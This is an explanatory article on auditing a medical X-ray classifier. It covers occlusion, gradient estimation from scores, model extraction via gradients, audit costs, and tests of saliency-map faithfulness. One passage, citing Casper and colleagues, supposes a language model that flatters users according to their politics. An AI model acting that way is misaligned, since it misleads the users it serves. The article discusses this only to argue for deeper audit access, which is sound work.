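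A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units takes more work to reconstruct. Its gradient stays the same as long as the same units stay on, and changes by a unit's contribution when that unit switches on or off. Milli and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the weights, someone who locates these changes can reconstruct a network with h hidden units from a number of gradient queries proportional to h log h. This number doesn't depend on the size of the image, whereas with scores alone the number of queries also grows in proportion to the number of input values.

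For deeper networks, they trained a copy to match both the predictions and the gradients of the original. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a copy of a small convolutional network reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, while a copy trained on predictions alone needed 1,000 queries. Returning SmoothGrad maps instead of raw gradients gave practically no protection against copying.

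The advantage was smaller for more complex networks. For VGG11 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, gradients cut the queries needed for 75% accuracy only about tenfold. They helped very little in training a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11. A supplier with a large X-ray classifier therefore has some reason to worry about gradients, but less than the results for small networks suggest.

Suppliers may need to protect private data as well as trade secrets. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies that used explanations to attack models or private data. Some of the attacks try to determine whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which a supplier that trained on patients' X-rays has good reason to prevent. According to the review, refusing to provide explanations doesn't remove the risk, because someone who can query a model can derive explanations from its predictions.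 An auditor making occlusion maps does the same thing for a legitimate purpose. Withholding gradients therefore makes a model harder to copy, but the scores the supplier returns still reveal some information.

Casper and colleagues argue that suppliers can give auditors deeper access without letting the weights leave their servers. An auditor could develop tests on a mock version of the model and send them to the supplier to run on the real one, or work at the supplier's offices under a confidentiality agreement. They cite International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors, who visit nuclear facilities in person. They also warn that keeping the weights on the server is not enough if the auditor can reconstruct them from other values. An auditor might be able to do this with gradients for unlimited images of their choice, so a supplier might agree to return maps for a fixed set of X-rays instead.

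### What the EU AI Act provides

The EU AI Act does not give the hospital a right to the weights. Article 25(4) requires companies that sell high-risk AI systems and the firms that supply their components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the seller needs to comply with the Act. This would help a scanner manufacturer that builds the pneumonia classifier into its own product, but not a hospital that buys the finished software.

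Under Article 74, suppliers of high-risk systems must give market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that enforce product rules, full access to documentation and to the training, validation and test data. The authorities can also obtain source code if they need it to check compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. An auditor working for the hospital has none of these powers. Rawal and colleagues conclude that even regulators will not always get full access to the model or be able to study its responses to new data.

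*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. For now, the hospital's access depends mainly on its contract.

### Estimating the gradient by finite differences

An auditor who can't obtain gradients can estimate them from scores. The simplest way is to brighten one input value slightly and see how much the score changes:

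gⱼ ≈ [f(x + s·eⱼ) − f(x)] / s

Here s is a small step, and eⱼ is an image with 1 at input value j and 0 everywhere else. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so the auditor needs 150,529 queries, one for each value and one for the original image.

Brightening a whole block at once takes far fewer queries than brightening each pixel separately. If the image is divided into 196 blocks of 16 × 16 pixels, the auditor needs only 197 queries. The result for each block is the sum of its pixels' derivatives, so derivatives of 3, −3, 3 and −3 cancel, as they do in a smoothed gradient map.

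Sliding-window occlusion with the same 196 blocks also takes 197 queries. It differs from finite differences only in replacing each block's content instead of changing it slightly. Since both methods take the same number of queries, the auditor can choose between them according to the question. The hospital wants to know what happens without the token, and occlusion answers that more directly.

If the step is very small, rounding may hide the change in the score. A larger step makes the change visible but gives a less accurate estimate of the derivative.

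### Estimating the gradient from random noise

The auditor can also change every pixel at once. Let ε be random noise with a separate normally distributed value for each input number, each with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed score F(x) is the average score over all such noisy copies of the image:

F(x) = E[f(x + ε)]

Write φ for the probability density of the noise, and u for the noisy image x + ε. The average becomes an integral over all possible noisy images:

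F(x) = ∫ f(u) φ(u − x) du

In this form x appears only inside φ, whose formula the auditor knows. Its derivative with respect to xᵢ is φ(u − x) × (uᵢ − xᵢ)/σ². Differentiating the integral therefore gives

∂F/∂xᵢ = ∫ f(u) × (uᵢ − xᵢ)/σ² × φ(u − x) du = E[f(x + ε) × εᵢ] / σ²

The last expression contains no derivative of f. The auditor sends n noisy copies of the image, multiplies each score by the noise in pixel i, averages the products and divides by σ². The result is positive if the score tends to be higher when the noise brightens the pixel.

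For an ordinary neural network, this equals the average gradient over the noisy copies, which SmoothGrad computes when it keeps the signs. The formula also works when f has no useful derivative. If the classifier returns only "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", the auditor can record 1 or 0, and F is the share of noisy copies labelled "pneumonia". This share changes gradually as the image changes, even though each label switches abruptly.

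*Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula under the name "likelihood ratio method". The paper measures the accuracy of the estimate by its cosine similarity to the true gradient. This is 100% when the two maps have the same pattern and close to zero when they are unrelated. The similarity was 7.8% with 1,000 noisy copies, 11.4% with 10,000 and 20.5% with 100,000.

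This result is poor mainly because each query returns one number, while the gradient contains 150,528. Suppose the score is linear near the image, and the auditor subtracts f(x) from every score before multiplying, which reduces the noise in the estimate without changing its average. The expected similarity is then about 1/√(1 + d/n), where d is the number of values to estimate and n is the number of copies. With 150,528 values and 10,000 copies, this is about 25%. If the auditor instead adds one noise value to each of 196 blocks, 1,000 copies give about 91%. Finite differences would need only 197 queries for those blocks, so random noise is useful mainly when the auditor wants a smoothed gradient or has only labels.

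Zhang and colleagues improved their estimate by adding noise to one random rectangle at a time. The similarity rose from 14.8% with rectangles half the size of the image to 38.5% with rectangles a tenth of its size. They do not report how many noisy copies they used for these figures. They prove that rectangles reduce the error when both methods use the same number of noisy copies per pixel. If each rectangle covers a tenth of the image, the rectangle method then needs ten times as many queries.

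Despite the low similarity, maps from the estimated gradients did slightly better on the deletion and insertion tests than maps from the true gradients. For Integrated Gradients on ResNet-18, the deletion score fell from 11.9 to 10.3 and the insertion score rose from 62.2 to 64.8. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to smoothing. This suggests that the maps can be useful, but it is not evidence that the gradients are accurate.

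When a system returns only a label, an auditor can replace the score with the distance between that label and the correct one in WordNet, a database that links words by meaning. For an image of a dog, "wolf" then counts as closer than "teapot". The distance adds no information if the classifier has only two labels.

### A link between LIME and SmoothGrad

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues derived the same formula from LIME in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021). Their variant, C-LIME, makes copies of the input with normally distributed noise added, whereas ordinary LIME for images hides superpixels. It then fits a linear model to the scores for those copies by least squares, without regularization or extra weight for copies closer to the original.

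When the noise values are independent, the least-squares weight for pixel i is the covariance between that pixel's value and the score, divided by the variance of the noise. Because the noise has mean zero, the covariance is E[f(x + ε) × εᵢ], so the weight equals ∂F/∂xᵢ. C-LIME and SmoothGrad therefore give the same map with enough copies, although C-LIME uses only scores and SmoothGrad uses gradients.

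An auditor can therefore still make a SmoothGrad map when the supplier keeps gradients secret, but doing so takes more copies of the image. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how many copies are enough to guarantee a given accuracy. The number for C-LIME contains an extra factor of d, the number of input values, which is 150,528 for the colour image. In practice, both methods needed far fewer copies than the guarantees suggest, but SmoothGrad still needed fewer than C-LIME. Those experiments used synthetic data and datasets from areas such as online shopping and finance, so they do not show how large the difference is for X-rays.

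C-LIME makes small changes rather than removing content, so the result does not mean that occlusion and gradient saliency are equivalent in general. For the same reason, C-LIME, like SmoothGrad, can miss a metal token that is clear enough to survive the noise.

### Training a substitute model

The auditor could also train a substitute network to imitate the supplier's classifier. The hospital would send its archive of X-rays to the supplier and record the scores, and the auditor would train the substitute to reproduce them. The auditor would have the substitute's weights and could use every kind of gradient saliency on it, but the maps would describe the substitute rather than the supplier's classifier.

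Rawal and colleagues show how misleading a substitute model can be. They repeated an audit by the news organisation The Markup, which had trained a model to imitate Amazon's product rankings. The Markup's model and an alternative of the same type with different settings both had an accuracy of 0.69. In the first model, the most important feature was whether Amazon owned the brand, followed by the product's reviews. The order of importance was different in the second model, so anyone who disliked the audit's findings could blame the choice of substitute.

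Image classifiers can have the same problem. Suppose the supplier's classifier relies on the hospital's token, and most X-rays with that token come from patients with pneumonia. A substitute could reproduce most of the scores from the lungs. The two models would disagree mainly on X-rays where the token and the lungs suggest different diagnoses, and the archive may contain few of these. An agreement of 95% on ordinary X-rays would then be weak evidence about whether the supplier's classifier relies on the token. Training the substitute on X-rays with the token covered would help, but the auditor would already have to suspect the token.

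A substitute model is more useful for finding features that the supplier's classifier may rely on than for confirming that it does. If the substitute's gradient map highlights a line of text, the auditor can cover that text on the original X-ray and query the supplier's classifier. A drop in the score is evidence that the classifier relies on the text, even if the substitute is inaccurate. The auditor should first check that the contract allows building a substitute, because a good one is the kind of copy the supplier wants to prevent.

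### Whether black-box access is enough for an audit

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor needs more than the ability to query the model. No auditor can test every possible input, so the results depend on which ones the auditor tries, and rare failures can go unnoticed. They also say that explanation methods based on changing the input are often misleading and can fail to identify which features cause the output. Such an audit gives the supplier little help in repairing any fault it reveals.

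White-box access can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a language model that might flatter users according to their politics. If nobody could tell a user's politics from the model's internal values, that would be better evidence against such flattery than any number of harmless answers. The hospital could similarly check whether the network's internal values reveal which hospital an X-ray came from. A gradient map would not settle this, because saturation can leave an important cue with a derivative of zero. Their case is therefore stronger for testing the network's internal values than for using gradient saliency.

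Occlusion can support a narrower claim about how the classifier's output depends on its input. If covering the token lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.55 and nothing else has changed, the edit caused the drop. This experiment tests the product itself and requires no theory of how the network works. The auditor still needs the usual checks, with other fills and on X-rays without a token, to rule out the appearance of the covering square as the cause.

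The hospital also only needs to know how the classifier behaves on X-rays like its own, so it can test a random sample from its archive. The proposed requirement is that covering the token should change the probability by less than 0.05 on at least 95% of X-rays. If 59 randomly chosen X-rays all pass, the auditor can be 95% confident that the requirement holds for the archive, because a classifier that failed on more than 5% of the archive would pass all 59 less than 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). This test takes 118 queries, two per X-ray.

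A classifier that passes this test could still rely on another cue that also identifies the hospital, or fail on X-rays from a new scanner. Failing the test is more conclusive, because the hospital can show the supplier the two images and their scores. Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose their access and methods so that readers can interpret the results. For this audit, that means reporting the model version, the fill, how the auditor chose the X-rays, and that nobody examined the network's weights.

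## What each method costs

The token test needs only 118 queries. An attribution map covers the whole image, and a single map can take from one pass through the network to 8,000 queries. If the supplier charges for each query or limits how many the hospital can send, the number of queries per X-ray determines how many X-rays the auditor can examine.

### Counting the queries

For sliding-window occlusion, the number of queries follows from the size of the image, the window and the stride. If the image is H pixels wide, the window w and the stride s, the window can start at pixel 0, s, 2s and so on up to H − w. That gives (H − w)/s + 1 positions along each side, rounded down. A square image therefore needs

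Queries = ((H − w)/s + 1)² + 1

where the last 1 is the unedited image. For the 64-pixel window and stride of 8 that Petsiuk and colleagues used on 224-pixel images, this gives 160/8 + 1 = 21 positions per side, 21 × 21 = 441 edited images and 442 queries in total.

If the stride doesn't divide H − w evenly, the windows miss a strip along two edges of the image. A hospital's token could lie in that strip, so the auditor should add a final row and column of windows that touch those edges.

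The stride has the largest effect on the number of edited images. With the same window, a stride of 4 needs 1,681 images and a stride of 16 needs only 121. A longer stride is usually the easiest way to reduce the number, since heavily overlapping windows add less detail than they seem to.

With RISE and LIME, the auditor chooses the number of queries directly. Petsiuk and colleagues ran RISE with 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, and ran LIME with 1,000 samples, the number set in its published code.

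A plain gradient takes one forward pass and one backward pass. The backward pass needs roughly as much arithmetic as the forward pass if the software computes derivatives for the pixels but not the weights, so the map takes about as much computation as two queries. SmoothGrad with 50 noisy copies takes about as much as 100 queries, and Integrated Gradients with 20 to 300 steps takes about as much as 40 to 600. With 300 steps, Integrated Gradients needs more computation than the 442-query sliding window.

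### Measured times and why they disagree

*Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) reports both timings and query counts. On ResNet50 with an Nvidia Tesla P100 graphics card, RISE took 13.19 seconds per image for 8,000 queries. The paper's own method, based on Sobol indices, took 6.38 seconds for 3,936. Both methods ran a little over 600 queries per second, so the time was almost proportional to the number of queries.

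A plain gradient took 0.031 seconds on the same card. RISE took only about 425 times as long, although it does about 4,000 times as much computation. This is probably because the card processed the masked images in batches of 64, whereas a single image leaves most of a graphics card idle.

The table compares these results with two later benchmarks, in seconds per image.

| Method | Fel and colleagues (ResNet50, Tesla P100) | Muzellec and colleagues (ResNet50, Nvidia T4) | Nishankar and colleagues (average of eight networks, unnamed Nvidia card) |
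|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.031 | 0.008 | 0.032 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.015 | 0.052 | 0.027 |
| SmoothGrad | – | 0.47 | 0.021 |
| Integrated Gradients | – | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| LIME | – | – | 1.5 |
| Sliding-window occlusion | – | 3.7 | 11.0 |
| Sobol indices | 6.4 | 5.8 | – |
| RISE | 13.2 | 6.3 | 0.67 |

Muzellec and colleagues found sliding-window occlusion faster than RISE, while Nishankar and colleagues found it 16 times slower. Neither group states the window, the stride or the number of masks, so the cause is uncertain. A very short stride could explain part of the slowdown, but probably not all of it. If RISE used 4,000 masks and both methods processed each image at the same speed, the sliding window would have needed about 66,000 positions, which is more than the 50,176 pixels in the image. Either RISE used fewer masks, or the software ran the occluded images one at a time and the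 masked ones in batches.

Nishankar and colleagues call 11 seconds per image unmanageable and report that this is about 500 times as long as SmoothGrad takes. That ratio depends on the set-up and would not hold for another auditor. Their SmoothGrad time is also odd, because SmoothGrad computes at least one gradient yet took less time than the plain gradient, possibly because the plain gradient's timing included some of the graphics card's start-up work. Muzellec and colleagues found that SmoothGrad took 60 times as long as the plain gradient, which is closer to the ratio expected from the arithmetic.

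Software may also explain why reported Grad-CAM times differ. Grad-CAM's backward pass stops at a late layer, so it should be faster than a plain gradient. Fel and colleagues found that it was, but in Muzellec and colleagues' benchmark it was almost seven times slower.

Run time also depends on the network. On the same T4 card, a RISE map took 4.9 seconds for a vision transformer and 15.3 seconds for ConvNeXt.

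Methods that use gradients can still be slow. Fel and colleagues also timed Extremal Perturbation, which uses gradients to adjust a mask repeatedly until it finds the most important region. It took 26.5 seconds per image, twice as long as RISE.

For an auditor who has the weights, most of these differences are small in practice, because the auditor can usually wait a few hours for results. At 600 queries per second, occlusion maps of 1,000 X-rays would take about 12 minutes at 442 queries each, and RISE maps with 8,000 masks each would take about 3.7 hours. Plain gradients would take about half a minute.

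### Replacing occlusion on prostate slides

Speed matters more when images are very large and developers need new maps after every change to the model. In *Beyond Occlusion*, Krebs, Obdržálek and colleagues (2025) looked for a faster replacement for occlusion in a classifier that detects prostate cancer in scanned tissue. Each slide is 105,185 × 221,772 pixels, so the software cuts it into overlapping 512 × 512-pixel tiles and classifies each tile that contains tissue.

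HiResCAM is a relative of Grad-CAM that multiplies the feature maps by their derivatives cell by cell instead of averaging the derivatives first. On an Nvidia A40 card, it took 0.08 seconds per tile, while occlusion took 1.06 seconds. For a slide with 1,499 tiles, HiResCAM took 2.2 minutes and occlusion took 26.9. Occlusion also used 36.3 gigabytes of the card's memory, compared with 1.6 for HiResCAM, presumably because the occlusion software processed many edited copies at once.

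The time for all 87 slides fell 40-fold, from 3.3 days with occlusion to 2 hours with HiResCAM, but the time per tile fell only about 13-fold. The 13-fold figure is a better estimate of the time saved by changing methods, because the two totals differ in other ways. The two-hour run used the team's own HiResCAM code rather than the public library they had timed, and the old occlusion runs averaged about 55 minutes per slide, twice as long as the slide in the timing test.

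Krebs and colleagues then checked whether the faster maps were good enough. They removed the 10% to 50% of pixels that each map ranked highest, using a fill designed to reveal less about the shape of the removed area, and measured how the classifier's score changed. HiResCAM and two related methods did better than occlusion on this test. HiResCAM maps also matched pathologists' outlines of the cancer more closely than occlusion maps did.

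Krebs and colleagues also measured how well the new maps agreed with the occlusion maps, and HiResCAM scored consistently well. They used occlusion as the standard because an earlier study had found that its maps highlighted tissue patterns that pathologists recognise. The agreement shows that HiResCAM can replace occlusion in their work, but both kinds of map could contain the same mistakes.

Finally, a pathologist reviewed maps of all 87 slides from HiResCAM and from CAM, an older method that weights the feature maps with the network's final-layer weights. He did not see the occlusion maps. He judged that both methods found the known cancer patterns, but that HiResCAM was more sensitive to two of them and so produced "much more false positive labels". Krebs and colleagues conclude that the switch did not reduce quality, which is hard to reconcile with the pathologist's remark. CAM took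 half as long as HiResCAM and, like occlusion, it also shows evidence against cancer.

The team could switch because it had the weights. An auditor with black-box access has to reduce the number of queries instead.

### Making a map with fewer queries

The simplest way to reduce the number of edited images is the coarse-to-fine search described earlier. Dividing a 224-pixel image into squares 14 pixels wide takes 256 edited images. Starting with quarters of the image and subdividing only the square with the largest drop in score takes four rounds of four, or 16 edited images. Subdividing the three squares with the largest drops after each round takes 40, though duplicate evidence can still lead to the wrong squares.

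Bayesian optimisation uses the answers so far to decide where to place the next window. Mokuwe, Burke and Bosman (2020), in *Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation*, apply it to occlusion as follows:

1. Hide a window at a random position and record the change in the score.
2. Fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the change for every other position and window size and gives the uncertainty of each prediction.
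3. Choose the window with the greatest expected improvement on the best result so far. This favours places where the predicted change is large or very uncertain.
4. Hide that window, add the result to the data and return to step 2.

The final predictions form the map. Mokuwe and colleagues tested the method on 500 ImageNet photographs with VGG16 and found that 200 steps were usually enough. The window could be any of eight widths from 50 to 150 pixels. Trying all eight with a stride of 8 would take 2,213 edited images, about 11 times as many as the search used.

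However, the method searches for the window with the largest effect, which may not suit an auditor looking for shortcuts. If diseased lung lowers the score by 0.5 and the token lowers it by 0.1, most of the later windows will fall on the lung. The narrowest window is also 50 pixels, much larger than a typical token. Because each query depends on the previous answer, the auditor cannot send the queries in batches.

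Fel and colleagues reduce the count by choosing random masks more carefully. They divide the image into d regions and make two sets of N masks, A and B, which dim each region by varying amounts. Instead of drawing the masks independently, they use a sequence that spreads them evenly over the possible combinations. For each region i, they then make a third set, C, which copies A except that the values for region i come from B. The importance of region i, including its joint effects with other regions, is

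Tᵢ = (1 / (2N × V)) × Σ (f(Aⱼ) − f(Cⱼ))², summed over j = 1, …, N

Here f(Aⱼ) is the score for the image under the j-th mask in A, and V is the variance of the scores for set A. Each comparison changes only region i, so any difference in the score comes from that region. The method takes N queries for A, N for B and N for each of the d regions, or N(d + 2) in total. With N = 32 and 11 × 11 = 121 regions, this is 3,936, about half of RISE's 8,000. A finer grid takes more queries, and one of 28 × 28 regions would take 25,152.

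Because the formula squares the differences, it does not show whether a region raises or lowers the score. Finding this out requires hiding each region once, which takes another 122 queries.

Fel and colleagues made 10,000-query maps with Sobol indices and RISE, then checked how closely shorter runs reproduced the ranking of the regions. After 1,000 queries, the rank correlation was 0.8 for Sobol indices and 0.65 for RISE. After 7,000, it was 0.97 and 0.73. RISE's sampling noise therefore remains large even after thousands of queries, although this test doesn't measure whether either method's maps are correct.

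Fel and colleagues also tried only 492 queries, one-sixteenth as many as RISE uses. The deletion score worsened from 0.121 to 0.151. They call this competitive, but Grad-CAM scored a better 0.141 on the same network. The 492-query map may still be good enough to choose X-rays for closer study.

A related method uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) to measure how strongly the score depends on whether a region is visible. In Muzellec and colleagues' benchmark, it took 27% less time than RISE on ResNet50, 11% less on ConvNeXt and 49% less on a vision transformer. Using Sobol indices cut the time by 8%, 25% and 30% respectively, much less than the half that Fel and colleagues measured. The two studies probably used different settings, so an auditor should compare query counts rather than percentages.

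### Training a network to draw the maps

A developer can also train a second network to produce an attribution map in a single pass. Dabkowski and Gal proposed an early version in 2017. As Mokuwe and colleagues explain, their method looks for a region that is enough for the classifier to recognise the object, and that the classifier cannot recognise the object without. It uses the classifier's internal feature maps, so the hospital could not use it with only black-box access.

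An auditor could train such a network on occlusion maps instead, but would first have to compute those maps. With 5,000 training X-rays and 4,000 RISE masks for each, that would take 20 million queries. This could make sense for a supplier that wants to show a map beside every diagnosis for years, but not for an audit of 1,000 X-rays.

A network trained to predict occlusion maps also learns what those maps usually look like in its training data. If only 1 in 500 training X-rays contains a particular hospital's token, the network may learn to highlight the lungs and leave out the token, even though the classifier responds to it. It would also reproduce errors in the occlusion maps it was trained on, such as those caused by a black fill. It is least reliable on unusual images, where an auditor most needs the map. It also needs new training data whenever the supplier updates the classifier.

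### A budget for 1,000 X-rays

Suppose an online image service charges $1 per 1,000 queries and answers ten queries per second. These numbers are invented, and an auditor can replace them with the supplier's own. The table shows what it would cost to examine 1,000 X-rays with each method, using one fill.

| Method | Queries per X-ray | Total queries | Price | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering the token | 2 | 2,000 | $2 | 3 minutes |
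| 49 separate windows | 50 | 50,000 | $50 | 1.4 hours |
| Bayesian optimisation, 200 steps | 201 | 201,000 | $201 | 5.6 hours |
| Sliding window, 64 pixels, stride 8 | 442 | 442,000 | $442 | 12 hours |
| LIME, 1,000 samples | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | $1,000 | 28 hours |
| Sobol indices, 121 regions | 3,936 | 3,936,000 | $3,936 | 4.6 days |
| RISE, 4,000 masks | 4,000 | 4,000,000 | $4,000 | 4.6 days |
| RISE, 8,000 masks | 8,000 | 8,000,000 | $8,000 | 9.3 days |

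At these prices, even RISE is affordable for many organisations. Repeating each map with four fills multiplies the cost by about four.

If a medical software supplier charges $1 for every X-ray and counts each edited copy as a new one, all the prices in the table rise a thousandfold. Covering the token on 1,000 X-rays then costs $2,000, the sliding-window maps cost $442,000 and the smaller RISE run costs $4 million. A daily limit can be just as restrictive, since the sliding-window maps take more than a year at 1,000 queries a day.

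The auditor can save most of this by using the methods that need the most queries on fewer X-rays. For example, the auditor could cover the token on all 1,000 X-rays, make 49-window maps of 100, sliding-window maps of the 20 most suspicious, and 4,000-mask RISE maps of five. This takes 35,840 queries, fewer than making 49-window maps of the full set. The 100 X-rays should be a random sample, because an auditor who maps only those that fail the token test will find little except the token.

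People also have to look at the maps. If a radiologist spends 30 seconds on each, 1,000 maps take more than eight hours, whichever method made them. At $200 an hour, that costs about $1,700, almost four times the price of the sliding-window queries at the cheaper rate.

### When the weights are worth paying for

Computing a gradient map costs almost nothing, but obtaining the weights may cost a lot. The supplier and the hospital have to agree on confidentiality, security and liability, and an engineer has to get the model running. Suppose this takes 40 hours of legal work at $300 an hour and 40 hours of engineering at $150 an hour, a total of $18,000. At $1 per 1,000 queries, that would buy 18 million queries, enough for about 40,000 sliding-window maps or 4,500 RISE maps with 4,000 masks each. A hospital that needs maps of 1,000 X-rays would therefore spend less on queries than on obtaining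 the weights.

At $1 per query, however, the $18,000 would buy only 40 sliding-window maps, so the weights would pay for themselves early in the audit. Much of the benefit would come from running occlusion on the hospital's own computer without paying for queries. An auditor can therefore get most of the saving from any arrangement that makes queries free, such as a copy of the program that runs at the hospital but keeps the weights encrypted, or a fixed allowance of audit queries in the contract.

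Each model update adds to the cost of both routes. With black-box access, the auditor has to pay for the queries again. With access to the weights, the hospital needs a new copy of the model, and the engineer may have to adapt the software again if the supplier has changed the network's design.

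## How the maps are tested, and what the tests show

A RISE map and a gradient map of the same X-ray often differ, and nobody knows what the correct map of a real classifier looks like. Researchers therefore test maps indirectly. They randomize the network's weights and check whether the map changes, remove the pixels a map ranks highest and check whether the classifier's score falls, or build images in which only one object can determine the answer and check whether the map highlights it. All these tests have flaws, and occlusion does better than gradient saliency on some and worse on others.

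### Scrambling the network

An edge detector outlines the shapes in a picture without using any classifier, yet its output can look much like an attribution map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* to catch maps that are little better than an edge detector's output. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. If the map of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map can't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

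The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which produces crisp maps by setting negative derivatives to zero at every ReLU unit during the backward pass, failed. In the first test, its maps did not change even when every layer was random. Guided Grad-CAM, the combined map that showed the tiger cat's stripes, multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation and failed in the same way. On one measure of visual similarity, however, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

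For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the map values. For example, an image might have four pixels with brightness 0, 0, 1 and 1, and their derivatives might be 3, −2, 1 and −1 in the trained network and −1, 4, −2 and 1 in the random one. Gradient times input then gives 0, 0, 1 and −1 for the trained network and 0, 0, −2 and 1 for the random one. Without signs, both maps are dark on the left and bright on the right, because multiplying by brightness sets the dark pixels to zero. But the two maps have opposite signs at both bright pixels. Adebayo and colleagues found this pattern in real networks. A bird's outline remained visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers, but the correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

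*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that guided backpropagation may have failed because of the images used in the test. If a handwritten digit is the only thing in the picture, the correct map of a trained network highlights the digit, and a random network may respond mainly to the digit too. The two maps can then match even if the method is sound.

They therefore designed tasks in which the maps for trained and random networks ought to differ. One task used pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, in which only the espresso determined the label. In their examples, guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for a random one. The plain gradient did the same, so the redesigned test gave no reason to prefer either method.

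This shows that guided backpropagation can respond to the weights, but not that it does so on ordinary images. If an X-ray's map looks the same with random weights, the auditor can't learn anything about the classifier from it, whatever the reason. Yona and Greenfeld have a stronger argument when they warn that passing the test may mean little, since a map that depended on the weights in a meaningless way would also pass.

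### Whether occlusion passes automatically

In the master's thesis *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, Sakowicz (2022) argues that black-box methods pass the randomisation test in principle. They use only the model's scores, so if random weights ruin the scores, the map must be wrong as well. Sakowicz adds that RISE's developers confirmed this by experiment in a later paper on object detection.

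However, different scores can produce similar maps. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input also depend only on the function the network computes, yet the input image was visible in their maps. Occlusion with a black fill has the same weakness, because a window that covers only the black background of a handwritten digit gives a drop of zero whether the weights are trained or random. On a linear classifier, single-pixel occlusion with black gets the same test result as gradient times input because the two maps are identical.

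RISE maps can also look alike if the tester uses the same random masks for both networks, because both maps then share some sampling noise. Drawing new masks for the second network avoids this.

In practice, RISE seems to pass. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, measured the rank correlation between maps from original and randomised versions of four networks. The average was −0.017 for RISE, 0.016 for Integrated Gradients and 0.075 for the plain gradient, where zero means no relation. The test therefore gives little reason to prefer RISE to either gradient method. It also requires changing the weights, so the hospital's auditor could not run it on the pneumonia classifier without the supplier's help.

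### Deletion and insertion

Researchers often measure faithfulness with the deletion and insertion tests, which need only scores. Petsiuk and colleagues run the deletion test as follows:

1. Record the probability of the predicted class for the untouched image.
2. Set a fixed number of the highest-ranked pixels to zero and record the new probability.
3. Do the same with the next-highest pixels, and continue until every pixel is zero.
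4. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed. The area under the curve is the deletion score.

If a map ranks the right pixels first, the probability falls quickly and the area is small. Suppose the probability goes from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0 as the tester removes successive quarters of the image. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.21. If the probability goes from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0 with another map's ranking, the area is 0.51.

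The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a larger area under the curve is better. Petsiuk and colleagues chose blur because restoring pixels on a plain canvas can create misleading shapes, such as an oval patch that might look like a balloon. They used a constant value for deletion because blur can leave evidence in place.

The table gives their results on ImageNet photographs.

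| Method | Deletion, ResNet50 (lower is better) | Insertion, ResNet50 (higher is better) | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

RISE has the best score in every column and the sliding window has the worst, though both are occlusion methods. Grad-CAM, the only method in the table that uses gradients, comes third each time. On deletion for VGG16, RISE leads LIME by only 0.003, which is about how much RISE's own runs vary. RISE also used far more queries than the other methods, so the table does not show which would do best with the same number of queries.

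### How the test can favour occlusion

Muzellec and colleagues warned about the resemblance between occlusion and the deletion test. It matters most when black patches mislead the classifier, because they then distort the map and the test in the same direction. Suppose the pneumonia classifier ignores the ribs, but a black patch over them looks so strange that the probability falls. An occlusion map wrongly highlights the ribs. The deletion test then blacks them out early, the probability falls, and the map gets a good score. A gradient map that correctly leaves the ribs dark may score worse.

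Changing the fill gives some idea of how much this matters. Møller and colleagues subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score on ConvNeXt with three different fills. RISE beat Integrated Gradients by 0.076 with zeros, 0.128 with random noise and 0.038 with blur. RISE therefore leads even when the test and the map use different fills, though its lead varies more than threefold. All three versions of the test still hide pixels, as RISE does, so they can't remove its advantage entirely.

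Some newer methods optimise the test result directly. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a greedy search that starts with every region hidden and repeatedly reveals the one that raises the score most. This is close to running the insertion test and choosing the best region at each step. The paper reports that such searches score best on the insertion and deletion tests, and describes the faithfulness of RISE and similar methods as only moderate.

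Møller and colleagues trained a second network, Ra-NEM, to rank pixels so as to score well on the insertion and deletion tests. Its average score over four networks, again insertion minus deletion, was 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE, 0.374 for Integrated Gradients and 0.294 for the plain gradient. On VGG16, however, Ra-NEM came fifth, 0.139 behind RISE, which came first. Møller and colleagues reason that if these scores measure something desirable, a method should aim for them. That is a fair way to build a method, but a high score from a method trained to achieve it is weak evidence that the map is correct in any other sense.

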